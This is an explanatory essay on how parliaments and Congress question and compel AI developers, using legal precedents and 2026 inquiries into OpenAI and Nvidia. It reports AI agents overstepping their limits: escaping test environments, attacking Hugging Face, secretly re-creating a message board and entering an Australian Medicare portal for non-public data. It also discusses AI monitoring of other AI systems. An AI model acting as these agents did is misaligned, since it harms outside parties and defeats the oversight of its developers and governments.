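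Both chambers authorize their committees to issue subpoenas. Many House committees let the chair sign one without a vote. Senate committees set their own rules, and many require either a vote or the agreement of the ranking member, who is the senior member of the minority party. Once a committee agrees to issue a subpoena, it can do so in a day, but compliance takes much longer. Lawyers argue over which employees' emails to search, which dates to cover, and whether committee staff may take copies or must read sensitive files on the company's premises. A company that objects must normally raise its objections with the committee, which rules on them itself.

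A House subpoena lapses when the two-year Congress ends, which next happens on 3 January 2027, and the new House has to issue it again. A company that receives a House subpoena in the autumn of an election year may gain a lot by negotiating slowly, especially if it expects the new majority to be friendlier. The Senate, by contrast, regards itself as a continuing body because only a third of its seats are up for election at a time.

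### What the courts allow

The US Constitution does not mention congressional investigations, but the Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that Congress can compel private individuals to provide information for them. A Senate committee investigating Harry Daugherty's conduct as attorney general ordered his brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio, to testify and bring bank records. Mally refused, and the Senate sent an officer to arrest him. The justices upheld the Senate's power because legislators need information to legislate wisely, and some people will not give it voluntarily. The information had only to concern a subject on which Congress could pass a law. Mally Daugherty held no government post, so the decision applies directly to people who run companies.

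*Watkins v. United States* (1957) limited when a witness can be convicted of contempt for refusing to answer a committee's questions. John Watkins, a trade union organizer, answered the House Un-American Activities Committee's questions about himself but would not name people who he believed had left the Communist Party. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the committee had not made clear how its questions about them related to its subject. A witness who could go to jail for refusing to answer must be able to tell whether the question is pertinent. The Court added that Congress has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure".

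A committee's demands must serve a legislative purpose, but an AI developer will find it hard to use this limit against a careful committee. A committee studying how AI agents escape from tests, for example, can explain why it needs the logs of an escape to consider possible legislation. A demand for documents simply to establish a company's guilt would be easier to challenge, since trials are for the courts. The House letter to OpenAI called for an investigation into the company's "culpability", a word that a committee's lawyers would probably remove from a subpoena. A committee is still allowed to uncover wrongdoing during a genuine legislative inquiry.

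A company generally cannot sue to stop a subpoena before the committee tries to enforce it. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), an antiwar organization sued after a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the organization's records from its bank. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which protects legislators from lawsuits over their legislative work, barred the suit, but by then litigation had delayed the subcommittee for almost five years. Subpoenaing a third party is also a practical way to investigate an AI developer, because a cloud provider or outside evaluator may hold some of the developer's records and have less reason to fight for them.

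In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court told lower courts to look more closely at congressional subpoenas for a president's personal information. House committees had demanded President Trump's personal financial records from his accountants and banks. Courts must now consider whether the committee really needs the president's papers, whether the request is broader than necessary, how well the committee has shown its legislative purpose, and what burden the subpoena puts on the president. These considerations arise from the rivalry between Congress and the president, so they do not protect a private company's ordinary records. A subpoena for an AI company's test logs still falls under the older, more lenient rules. But a company that has dealt closely with a president might try to invoke *Mazars*, or executive privilege, for some of its correspondence with him.

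### What a company can withhold

The Fifth Amendment lets people, but not companies, refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them. A company's chief executive can decline to answer questions on this ground, but generally cannot use it to withhold the company's records.

It is less settled whether companies can withhold legal advice from Congress. Committees have long maintained that the attorney-client privilege, which keeps such advice confidential in court, does not bind Congress, and chairs decide case by case whether to respect it. The Supreme Court said in *Mazars* that people who receive congressional subpoenas keep this privilege, but the remark was not needed to decide the case, so the question remains open. This matters after an accident because a developer that has its lawyers direct the internal investigation may claim that the findings are privileged.

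Trade secrets have no automatic protection from a congressional subpoena. A company can ask a committee to accept redactions or keep documents confidential, and committees often agree, but they are not required to. If a member reads a secret aloud in a hearing, the Speech or Debate Clause protects her from being sued. Developers have reason to worry about disclosure, since a detailed account of how a safeguard works may help someone defeat it, so committees have to earn some trust to get full cooperation.

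Lying to a committee is a crime, whether or not the witness is under oath. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code covers knowingly false statements about important facts in a committee's investigation, and perjury covers sworn testimony. Each carries up to five years in prison. Section 1001 refers to investigations under the authority of a committee or another congressional body, so it probably does not cover replies to members who write on their own initiative. If so, OpenAI ran less legal risk in answering Casar than it would in answering a committee chair.

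Prosecutors rarely bring these cases, partly because a witness can give an unhelpful answer without saying anything false. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court overturned the perjury conviction of a film producer who had given a misleading but literally true answer about his bank accounts in a bankruptcy hearing. The justices expected the questioner to notice the evasion and ask again. A witness who says "I do not recall" is even harder to prosecute, because the prosecutor would have to prove that she did remember. Committee lawyers therefore need enough documents beforehand to confront a witness with what she wrote or read.

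### Contempt and court orders

If a company or witness still refuses to comply, the committee can recommend that the full House or Senate hold them in contempt, the offence of defying a legislature's lawful demand. Criminal contempt carries a fine and one to twelve months in jail. The chamber sends the case to the US attorney in Washington, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. After the House voted to hold Steve Bannon and Mark Meadows in contempt over its investigation of the 2021 attack on the Capitol, the department prosecuted Bannon but not Meadows.

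A contempt vote can come quickly when both parties want it. Ralph de la Torre, chief executive of the hospital company Steward Health Care, defied a subpoena to appear before a Senate committee on 12 September 2024. On 25 September the Senate voted unanimously to refer him for prosecution, and he soon left his post. But the senators did not get his testimony, since criminal contempt punishes a witness for refusing to testify but does not force him to do so. The executive branch also decides whether to prosecute. An AI company on good terms with the president may therefore think that q, the chance in the deterrence condition that detection leads to a penalty, is close to zero.

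Either chamber could in principle detain a witness itself, as the Senate did with Mally Daugherty, but neither has done so since the 1930s. A 1978 law gives the Senate a more practical option. It can vote to have its own lawyer, the Senate Legal Counsel, ask the federal district court in Washington to order compliance. The judge can hold anyone who disobeys the order in contempt of court and penalize them until they obey. The Justice Department has no say in this. The law largely exempts federal officials acting in their official capacity, so it is much more useful against companies than against the government.

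The House has no equivalent statute. It can vote to sue, but it must then persuade a court that it may bring the case, which gives the other side another issue to litigate. The Senate is therefore better equipped for a determined fight with a private company.

### The Senate's pursuit of Backpage

The Senate used its civil procedure against Backpage, a classified advertising website that carried a large share of online advertising for commercial sex in the United States. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, led by Republican Rob Portman and Democrat Claire McCaskill, wanted to know how the company screened advertisements for signs of sex trafficking, including of children. Subcommittee staff interviewed Backpage's general counsel in June 2015 but did not learn enough, so the subcommittee moved to compel the company to provide more information.

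| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 July 2015 | The subcommittee issues a subpoena to Backpage |
| 1 October 2015 | It withdraws that subpoena and sends a narrower one to the chief executive, Carl Ferrer |
| 3 November 2015 | It overrules his objections |
| 19 November 2015 | Ferrer fails to appear at a hearing |
| 17 March 2016 | The Senate votes 96 to 0 to seek a court order |
| 29 March 2016 | The Senate Legal Counsel applies to the district court |
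| 5 August 2016 | Judge Rosemary Collyer orders Ferrer to comply |
| 13 September 2016 | The Supreme Court declines to suspend the order |
| January 2017 | The subcommittee publishes its report and holds a second hearing |
| 21 March 2018 | The Senate passes a new law on online sex trafficking by 97 to 2 |
| 11 April 2018 | President Trump signs it |

Ferrer argued that the First Amendment protected Backpage's decisions about what to publish, and that the subpoena was too broad. Collyer rejected both arguments. The subcommittee eventually received more than a million pages, which revealed things that no interview had. Its report, *Backpage.com's Knowing Facilitation of Online Sex Trafficking* (2017), described a filter that deleted words such as "teenage" and "lolita" from users' advertisements. Backpage had removed evidence of crimes from the advertisements before publishing them.

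Backpage closed its adult section when the report came out, although many of the advertisements moved to other parts of the site. At the hearing, Ferrer and other current and former executives invoked the Fifth Amendment. The subcommittee could manage without their testimony because it already had the documents. An appeals court later found the dispute moot and vacated Collyer's order. The court also held that it had no power to order the subcommittee to return or destroy the documents.

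The court order came ten months after the second subpoena, the report after fifteen months and the statute after thirty. The new law removed part of websites' immunity for what their users posted and created a federal offence. But federal agents had seized Backpage five days before Trump signed it, and prosecutors relied on older laws. The Government Accountability Office, which audits programmes for Congress, found in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new offence in only one case. The investigation therefore did more to expose and pressure Backpage than the resulting law did to punish the company.

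The Backpage case shows that a Senate committee can defeat a company that resists at every stage. It is also close to the best case for the Senate, since no senator voted to protect a company that people associated with child trafficking. A popular AI developer would have more support in the Senate. It could also release several models in the time the Senate took to get documents about Backpage's ad-screening system, which had changed comparatively little.

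### Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI

Senator Josh Hawley was in a stronger position than Casar when he opened his inquiry into OpenAI, because he chairs the Senate's disaster management subcommittee, which belongs to the same parent committee as the investigators who pursued Backpage. On 9 September he sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a letter with 16 questions and a request for records, with a deadline of 1 October. According to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), he asked why the company had continued testing after seeing signs of rogue activity. He also asked OpenAI to identify every occasion since its founding on which its agents had compromised test environments or outside systems.

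Hawley mainly accused OpenAI of acting recklessly by letting the tests go on. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, notes that the evidence for this came from the company's own report. OpenAI had written that its staff did not understand the implications of what they saw in May, and that the agents quickly re-established their message board after tests resumed in July. Public documents could establish that the tests had continued, but Hawley needed internal ones to find out who had made that decision and what they knew.

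Hawley also complained that the outside reviewers could not query the internal model involved in 95 percent of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). Members of Congress gave different accounts of the period the reviewers had covered. Casar gave it as 26 June to 13 July, while a letter from Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, cited a newspaper report that OpenAI had supplied data on only a single week (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026). A committee with the underlying records would not have to rely on such second-hand descriptions.

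Blumenthal wrote to Altman on the same day as Hawley and set a deadline of 24 September, according to TechSpot. On 10 September another Democrat, Chris Van Hollen, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. OpenAI could respond to several senators at once by referring to work it had already published. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its spokesman saying the company had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report". That was a statement to the press, so it does not rule out a fuller private reply.

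Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September, the day before OpenAI's answers were due. Chris Painter, the president of METR, which had taken part in the outside review, told the senators that agents now work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail. Companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He urged both companies and the government to publish more about capabilities, safeguards and incidents. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that several senators supported Painter, and that Hawley argued for holding AI developers liable for harm as other manufacturers are. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

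Krishnan mentions no witness from OpenAI. The published accounts do not show whether the company answered the 16 questions or handed over documents by the deadline, and none mentions a subpoena. As far as the public record shows, Hawley had not compelled any testimony or documents. The hearing may still have been useful for legislation, since Painter could explain the general problem. But he could not testify about OpenAI's internal decisions, which METR's review had not covered. Senators who want answers about those decisions will have to question the people who made them.

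Mother Jones had predicted that OpenAI would probably not comply, and dismissed the inquiry as a mild concession to public opposition to the AI industry. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies. The prediction was based mainly on OpenAI's late and partial reply to House members. Those members had no power to compel a reply, so this is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a committee chair. A subpoena would be a better test of both sides. If the subcommittee had issued one on 2 October and the dispute had moved at the pace of the Backpage case, a court order would have come in August 2027.

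### Nvidia's executives under oath

Two months later, committees questioned Nvidia's leaders in much more depth. Nvidia supplies the chips that AI developers use to train and run their models, but is not a frontier AI developer. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced chips to China. Members of Congress wanted to know how some of them had got there anyway, and what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore that the Justice Department is investigating for possible smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

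Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours on 1 December in a closed session with two House committees, Foreign Affairs and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The only participants were the committees' chairs and ranking members, a lawyer for each of them, and Huang's own staff and lawyers. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified for nine and a half hours the next day. On 3 December Huang appeared in public before the Senate Banking Committee.

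Huang's account of smuggling became more specific over those three days. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Foreign Affairs, said that in the closed session Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of export rules, which he had previously denied. But WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that, according to Meeks, Huang did not specifically say Nvidia's chips were among them. At the Senate hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He said this happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to AP. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed export law and had not knowingly diverted anything.

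Similarly, in prepared remarks about Megaspeed on the Tuesday, Huang said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". The Justice and Commerce Departments had already disclosed that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025. On the Thursday, Huang told senators that Nvidia had tried to check what had happened to its chips, that Megaspeed had obstructed some of those checks, and that Teter had then stopped sales. He added that Nvidia had still found no proof of smuggling. Both statements can be true, because a supplier may cut off a customer on suspicion alone, but Huang disclosed much less on the Tuesday about why Nvidia was suspicious.

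Huang's and Teter's accounts conflicted most clearly over who was responsible for complying with export controls. Meeks said Huang had indicated that Teter was in charge, but Teter then told the committees he was not. Meeks concluded that nobody really was, according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker*. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of Foreign Affairs, said Teter had contradicted Huang "in a number of places" but "knew all the answers". The committees learned of this disagreement because they questioned the two men separately and at length. In a joint hearing, each could have adjusted his answer to match the other's.

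Mast also said that the phrases he heard most often from Huang were "I do not recall" and "I don't know." He gave no count, and the committees had not released the transcript when he spoke, though they said they planned to. Until they do, the public depends on politicians' summaries of what both witnesses said in private. Meeks and Mast largely agreed despite belonging to different parties, which makes their account more credible, but both were frustrated with Huang and neither is neutral.

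The committees also discovered a gap in the documents. Huang said that he had regularly deleted messages from messaging apps, including messages with President Trump, and promised to preserve them from then on. Because a subpoena cannot recover messages that no longer exist, a committee has reason to tell a company to preserve its records at the very start, even if it expects to negotiate for months over which of them it will see.

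Reports of the three days mention no congressional subpoena for either man. Nvidia described Huang's House appearance as part of its "commitment to transparency and open engagement with the government". The company also had strong reasons to cooperate. Republican chairs led the questioning in both chambers, and Democrats were about to take control of the House. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that the Justice Department had already sent Nvidia subpoenas and that the company was cooperating and was not a target. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, was also willing to subpoena members of Nvidia's board.

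On 30 November, the day before Huang's House session, Nvidia announced that it would hire a chief compliance officer for export controls and trade law, and require customers to use software that tracks its chips. The timing suggests that it wanted something to show the committees, but it could equally have been responding to the criminal investigation of Megaspeed or to its own falling share price.

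## How parliaments question AI companies based abroad

Congressional committees could question Nvidia's Jensen Huang at length partly because he lives and works in the United States. A parliament elsewhere can summon the chief executive of OpenAI or Anthropic, but the summons binds him only while he is within its jurisdiction. Treaties help courts gather evidence abroad, but a parliamentary inquiry is not a court case. An executive who stays in San Francisco can therefore decline, and risks little beyond bad publicity and difficulties if he later visits that country.

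Large developers have offices and subsidiaries abroad, and parliamentary committees in those countries can summon the people who work there. But local staff often work in sales, policy or law, and may know nothing about a test that engineers ran in California. Google DeepMind is an exception. Its headquarters are in London, so British MPs could summon the people who run it.

Even when a company is within a parliament's reach, the penalty may be too small to deter it. Australia's Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 lets either house jail a person for up to six months for contempt, but caps the fine for a company at A$25,000. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* put OpenAI's spending on a review of its agents' past conduct at more than US$500,000 a day, which exceeds the maximum fine in less than an hour.

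A ban would cost a company much more, but a committee can usually only recommend one. In 2023 the Chinese app WeChat refused to appear at an Australian inquiry into foreign interference, saying it had no employees in the country. The chairman, James Paterson, warned its owner that staying away could make the inquiry more likely to recommend a ban, according to The Straits Times' *Inquiry in Australia considers WeChat ban over security and influence risks*. WeChat still did not attend. About a million people in Australia used the app, many to talk to relatives in China, and some experts opposed a ban for that reason, so WeChat could reasonably doubt that the government would impose one.

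Public contracts are another source of leverage, but ministers sign them. A committee that wants to use a contract to get answers must first persuade the government, which may care more about attracting the company's investment.

### The breach of Medicare's statistics portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, and the agent was looking for answers to a task about public health data. It obtained non-public statistics, but OpenAI and the government both say it did not obtain anyone's personal details. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

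OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in August, while reviewing its training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public on 24 September and said he had expressed "extreme concern" to Altman.

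Australian officials had not noticed the intrusion. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed with a suggestion that it might never have come to light without the company's email. Oversight depended on OpenAI reporting the intrusion, and Australia had no rule requiring AI developers to report such incidents.

### Altman declines

Sarah Hanson-Young, a Greens senator, was already leading a Senate inquiry into the effects of AI and data centres. After Albanese's announcement she wrote to Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking them to appear in Canberra on 1 October, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Both declined. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026) reported that the companies blamed the short notice and that Anthropic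 had asked for another date.

The excuse was plausible, since the invitations had gone out only late the previous week. But OpenAI managed to send Kwon from the United States to a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The hearing was part of a separate inquiry by the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which Parliament had set up in August. Stan (2026) notes in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI* that the joint committee had not asked for either chief executive.

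Jo Briskey, a member of the governing Labor party, chaired the joint committee, with a Liberal senator as co-chair. Labor wants American AI companies to invest in Australia, so OpenAI may have expected a friendlier reception from the joint committee than from the Greens. There is no direct evidence that this was its motive, and it had already sent the joint committee a written submission. But attendance was voluntary, so the company could choose who questioned it.

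The day before, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had testified under oath to the New York City Council. According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own adversary'* (2026), the council's speaker said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them. A city council could therefore put pressure on these companies that Australia's national parliament could not. But the chief executives did not attend in New York either, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena.

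### Kwon's apology and Anthropic's answer

Kwon began his testimony with an apology. He said that OpenAI had delayed notifying people because it wanted to establish more facts first, and that its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts. He now thought it better to notify people even with partial information.

He also told the committee that OpenAI would immediately notify anyone affected by a future breach and give regular updates. He said the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and now monitored models in real time during training, with an alarm for forbidden contact with the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that the company was also setting up a local taskforce and would support mandatory disclosure of incidents.

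Early evidence suggested that OpenAI had begun to report breaches faster. A week before the hearing, it had told the state government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. It had reported the Medicare breach at least ten days after discovering it, and perhaps more than a month after. But this change came before Kwon testified, so Albanese's public anger probably mattered more than the committee's questions. Kwon also testified voluntarily, and no Australian law lets the committee punish OpenAI for breaking the promises he made.

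Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorized access to Australian government websites. He said it would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner" if it had found any. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) called this an apparent dig at OpenAI. The committee could not check the search, because the transcripts belong to Anthropic. Both companies' testimony is useful mainly because it commits them on the record to claims that later evidence could contradict.

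### What followed in Australia

A recent Australian case shows how little an inquiry can do without a scandal. The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), from a Senate committee, recommended a dedicated law for high-risk AI that would explicitly cover large language models. The committee had questioned large technology companies and complained of "the disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions" (quoted in TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*). The Australian Government (2026) took about sixteen months to respond.

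On 10 November, less than seven weeks after making the Medicare breach public, Albanese promised an AI safety regulator and legislated standards for every frontier developer that wants to operate in Australia. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), the standards would require security controls throughout a model's development and rapid notice of incidents, with financial penalties that the government had yet to specify. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

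The standards would set legal conditions on access to the Australian market, which is stronger than a committee chair's warning. They would also cover unreleased models like the one that entered the Medicare portal. Their strength will depend on the details, and the government's published commitments are weaker than some headlines suggest. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that immediate reporting would become mandatory. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation the government accepted, which was to "consider" mandatory reporting. Another recommendation was to explore a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct.

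These recommendations came from a rapid review that Albanese's own department led. The government published all eighteen recommendations but none of the review's findings. The joint committee had also sent Albanese early advice on 12 October, and the government said its measures matched that advice. Both the review and the committee were responding to the same breach, so it is hard to tell how much the committee added.

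It is also unclear how independent the advice was. David Pocock, an independent senator on the committee, said that an adviser in the prime minister's office had marked up a copy of the letter before the committee sent it. The news agency AAP saw the notes, which included suggested changes and the word "fine" beside some passages, according to The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026). Briskey and her co-chair insisted that the committee was working independently. Consulting the office first might have made the government more willing to accept the advice, but a committee that clears its advice with the prime minister's office is less able to criticise him.

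The committee's final report followed in late November with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to developers' systems. It suggests that the international network of AI safety institutes could do this work for models trained abroad. The committee also wants to bar regulators from penalizing a developer on the basis of its own incident reports, while still letting them investigate independently. This would make companies more willing to report but would weaken deterrence somewhat.

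The joint committee also asked for a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. An earlier committee had made a similar request so that Parliament would oversee the technology continuously, according to the Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*. The joint committee was temporary, and its members may have moved on to other work by the time a regulator exists. Its recommendations don't change the law by themselves.

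The inquiries obtained useful information from the Australian authorities. The federal police told one inquiry that they had not opened an investigation into OpenAI because nobody had formally reported a crime. A parliament can find out how its own officials respond to a foreign company even when the company's chief executive does not attend.

### Mark Zuckerberg's empty chair

British MPs had the same problem with Facebook in 2018, after the press revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The House of Commons committee on digital policy, chaired by the Conservative Damian Collins, was investigating disinformation and repeatedly asked Mark Zuckerberg to testify. He sent his chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, who answered questions for almost five hours in April. The committee then listed about 40 points that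 Schroepfer had not fully answered. Collins warned that he would issue a formal summons the next time Zuckerberg came to Britain.

In November Collins assembled legislators from nine countries in London, as what they called an International Grand Committee. Zuckerberg declined again, and the members left an empty chair beside the executive who came in his place. Acting together made the refusal more embarrassing, but it gave the nine parliaments no power to compel a man in California to attend.

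The committee was much more successful at obtaining documents. Six4Three, a small American app developer, was suing Facebook in California and had obtained internal Facebook papers, which the court had sealed. Six4Three's founder, Ted Kramer, visited London that November. Collins sent the Serjeant at Arms, who enforces the Commons' orders, to Kramer's hotel to demand the papers. When Kramer hesitated, officials escorted him to Parliament and warned him that he could be fined or imprisoned. He handed over the files, and his lawyers later told the California court that he had panicked.

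The committee published about 250 pages of the documents in December. They showed that Facebook had let some companies keep access to data about users' friends after restricting it for others. In a 2013 exchange, Zuckerberg approved a plan to cut off Vine, a video app owned by his rival Twitter. Facebook replied that Six4Three had picked the documents to support its lawsuit and that they lacked context. This criticism was partly fair, but Facebook could have sent Zuckerberg to give the committee that context.

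Canada's House of Commons tried next, when its ethics committee hosted the international group in Ottawa in May 2019 and summoned Zuckerberg and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg. Facebook sent two policy executives instead. The committee then voted for a summons that officials could serve if Zuckerberg or Sandberg entered Canada, but the summons lapsed when Parliament dissolved for an election that September.

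Collins's committee reported in February 2019 and called for an independent regulator with power over social media companies. Britain did not pass its Online Safety Act until October 2023, and the government had been preparing legislation before the committee reported. The results in Canada were disappointing, as two successive bills to strengthen privacy law died before Parliament could pass them.

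The Six4Three episode suggests that a parliament questioning a foreign AI developer should look for people within its jurisdiction who hold relevant records, such as former employees, outside evaluators, customers or litigants. This method depends on luck. Kramer happened to travel to London with the files, and another visitor would now know not to bring them.

### What British select committees can enforce

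Select committees of the House of Commons may "send for persons, papers and records". They usually invite witnesses informally, and most accept. If a witness refuses, the committee can issue a formal order. If the witness still refuses, the committee can report the matter to the whole House as a possible contempt.

The House has few ways to punish people who defy it. It last fined someone in 1666 and last detained a member of the public in 1880, and lawyers doubt that it could do either today without breaching the right to a fair trial. The warning to Kramer may therefore have been a bluff. Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign, refused to appear before the same disinformation inquiry. The House formally admonished him in April 2019, and that July he became the prime minister's most senior adviser. In 2022 the Commons privileges committee recommended making refusal a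 criminal offence, but the proposal has not become law.

British committees have more influence through their reports, because the government is expected to respond within two months and accepts a fair share of their recommendations. The Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026), which includes members of both houses, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September. It found that no single body coordinates AI regulation and that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, and it called for an AI bill. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers. The government's response was due by 14 November, but as far as the public record shows, ministers have not yet responded.

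The Commons business committee has focused more on frontier developers. It questioned them and their former employees at hearings, then called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, developers assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the hearings showed that developers use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The UK AI Security Institute tests models only if the companies agree. The committee wants a separate regulator that could demand independent checks, pause risky training and delay releases.

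The hearings were useful even though nobody had to hand over a secret document. Asking several companies the same question in public showed that they had no common standard, which one company's answer alone would not have shown.

### The European Parliament and the AI Act

The European Parliament has weaker powers to summon witnesses than the Commons, yet Zuckerberg did meet its political leaders in Brussels in May 2018. The European Union's new data protection law was to take effect three days later, which gave him a reason to cooperate. But the meeting was of limited use because the leaders asked all their questions before he answered any, which let him choose among them. Many of the leaders complained that he had avoided the hardest ones.

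Even the European Parliament's formal committees of inquiry cannot compel private individuals to testify. The Parliament's usual sanction is to withdraw lobbyists' access passes, as it did with Monsanto in 2017 and Amazon in 2024 after they declined to take part in hearings. It has far more influence as a legislator. Together with the Council, which represents national governments, it wrote the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

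The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce that law against general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model and order a company to withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In May 2026 Anthropic was earning at a rate of $47 billion a year, and a company with that turnover could be fined up to about $1.4 billion. Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it for the Commission to deal with.

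The act might not have covered the Medicare breach if it had happened in Europe. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI was still testing an unreleased model. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the Commission, but it is unclear how far that duty extends to a model available only inside the company.

Whether the AI Act constrains developers now depends largely on the Commission, and the Parliament has better tools for overseeing the Commission than for questioning companies. Commissioners must answer members' written questions and regularly appear before committees. The Parliament can also set up a committee of inquiry into failures to apply EU law. It did so after Volkswagen was caught cheating in emissions tests, but it did not conclude until 2017, after years of excess pollution, that both the Commission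 and national governments had been guilty of maladministration.

The Parliament's strongest sanction is to dismiss the entire Commission, which requires two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. An attempt in July 2025 failed, with 175 votes for and 360 against. Few members would dismiss the Commission over one slow AI investigation. The Parliament could also sue the Commission for failing to act, but judges give the Commission wide discretion over which cases to pursue.

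The EU can take years to enforce its law on online platforms. The Commission opened an investigation of Elon Musk's X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later, although members of the European Parliament had pressed it to move faster. The Commission also had to consider the US government, which has threatened tariffs over European digital rules. It faces the same pressures in enforcing the AI Act. The Parliament can make the Commission explain a delay in public, but it cannot open a case itself and has no general right to see the confidential files that would show whether the delay was justified.

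## What legislators can understand and check

A legislator who oversees a frontier developer can lack three kinds of knowledge. She may not know that a model exists or that an accident has happened. She may have heard the company's account but not know whether it is true. Or she may have an accurate statement but not understand what it implies.

Legislators need disclosure rules to learn that a model exists, independent tests to check whether the company's claims about it are true, and expert staff to explain what true claims mean. One of these rarely makes up for the lack of another. For example, advisers cannot analyse a model they don't know exists, and a committee without advisers may miss an alarming detail in a long disclosure.

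### Models that stay inside the company

Legislators can learn about a released model from customers' complaints, researchers' tests and journalists' reports, but they have none of these sources for a model that only the company's own staff use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that such models often have fewer safeguards and more access than the public versions. Some comply with any request, and some can change the company's code or start training runs. Legislators therefore know least about some of the most dangerous systems, such as the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

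Kwon and Casper examined how the EU AI Act, state laws in California and New York, and a federal bill treat internal models, and found gaps in all four. The state laws cover internal use but require summaries of risk, not the test data behind them. The federal bill, introduced by Hawley and Blumenthal in 2025, would let officials demand a model's code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). But officials would need to know which company to ask, and the bill's penalties apply only once a company releases a model. Kwon and Casper call this problem circular because overseers need information that they could compel companies to share only if oversight were already in place.

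Internal models also change continuously. A company has no customers to warn before it retrains a model or connects it to another system, so a quarterly summary may describe a model that has since changed several times. Regulators of other dangerous technologies start oversight earlier and check more often. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit their trial protocols before they test a drug on people.

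Even under a strict disclosure law, a company cannot disclose what it does not know. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week later. A law that requires companies to report incidents would therefore work much better if it also required them to monitor their internal models.

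### Checking what a company says

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, told a Senate subcommittee that without independent audits, lawmakers have to rely on companies' own accounts of what they are doing and why it is safe (*Written testimony of Helen Toner*, 2024). She recommended audits as a middle course between secrecy and full publication, since a company can show an auditor things it could not safely publish.

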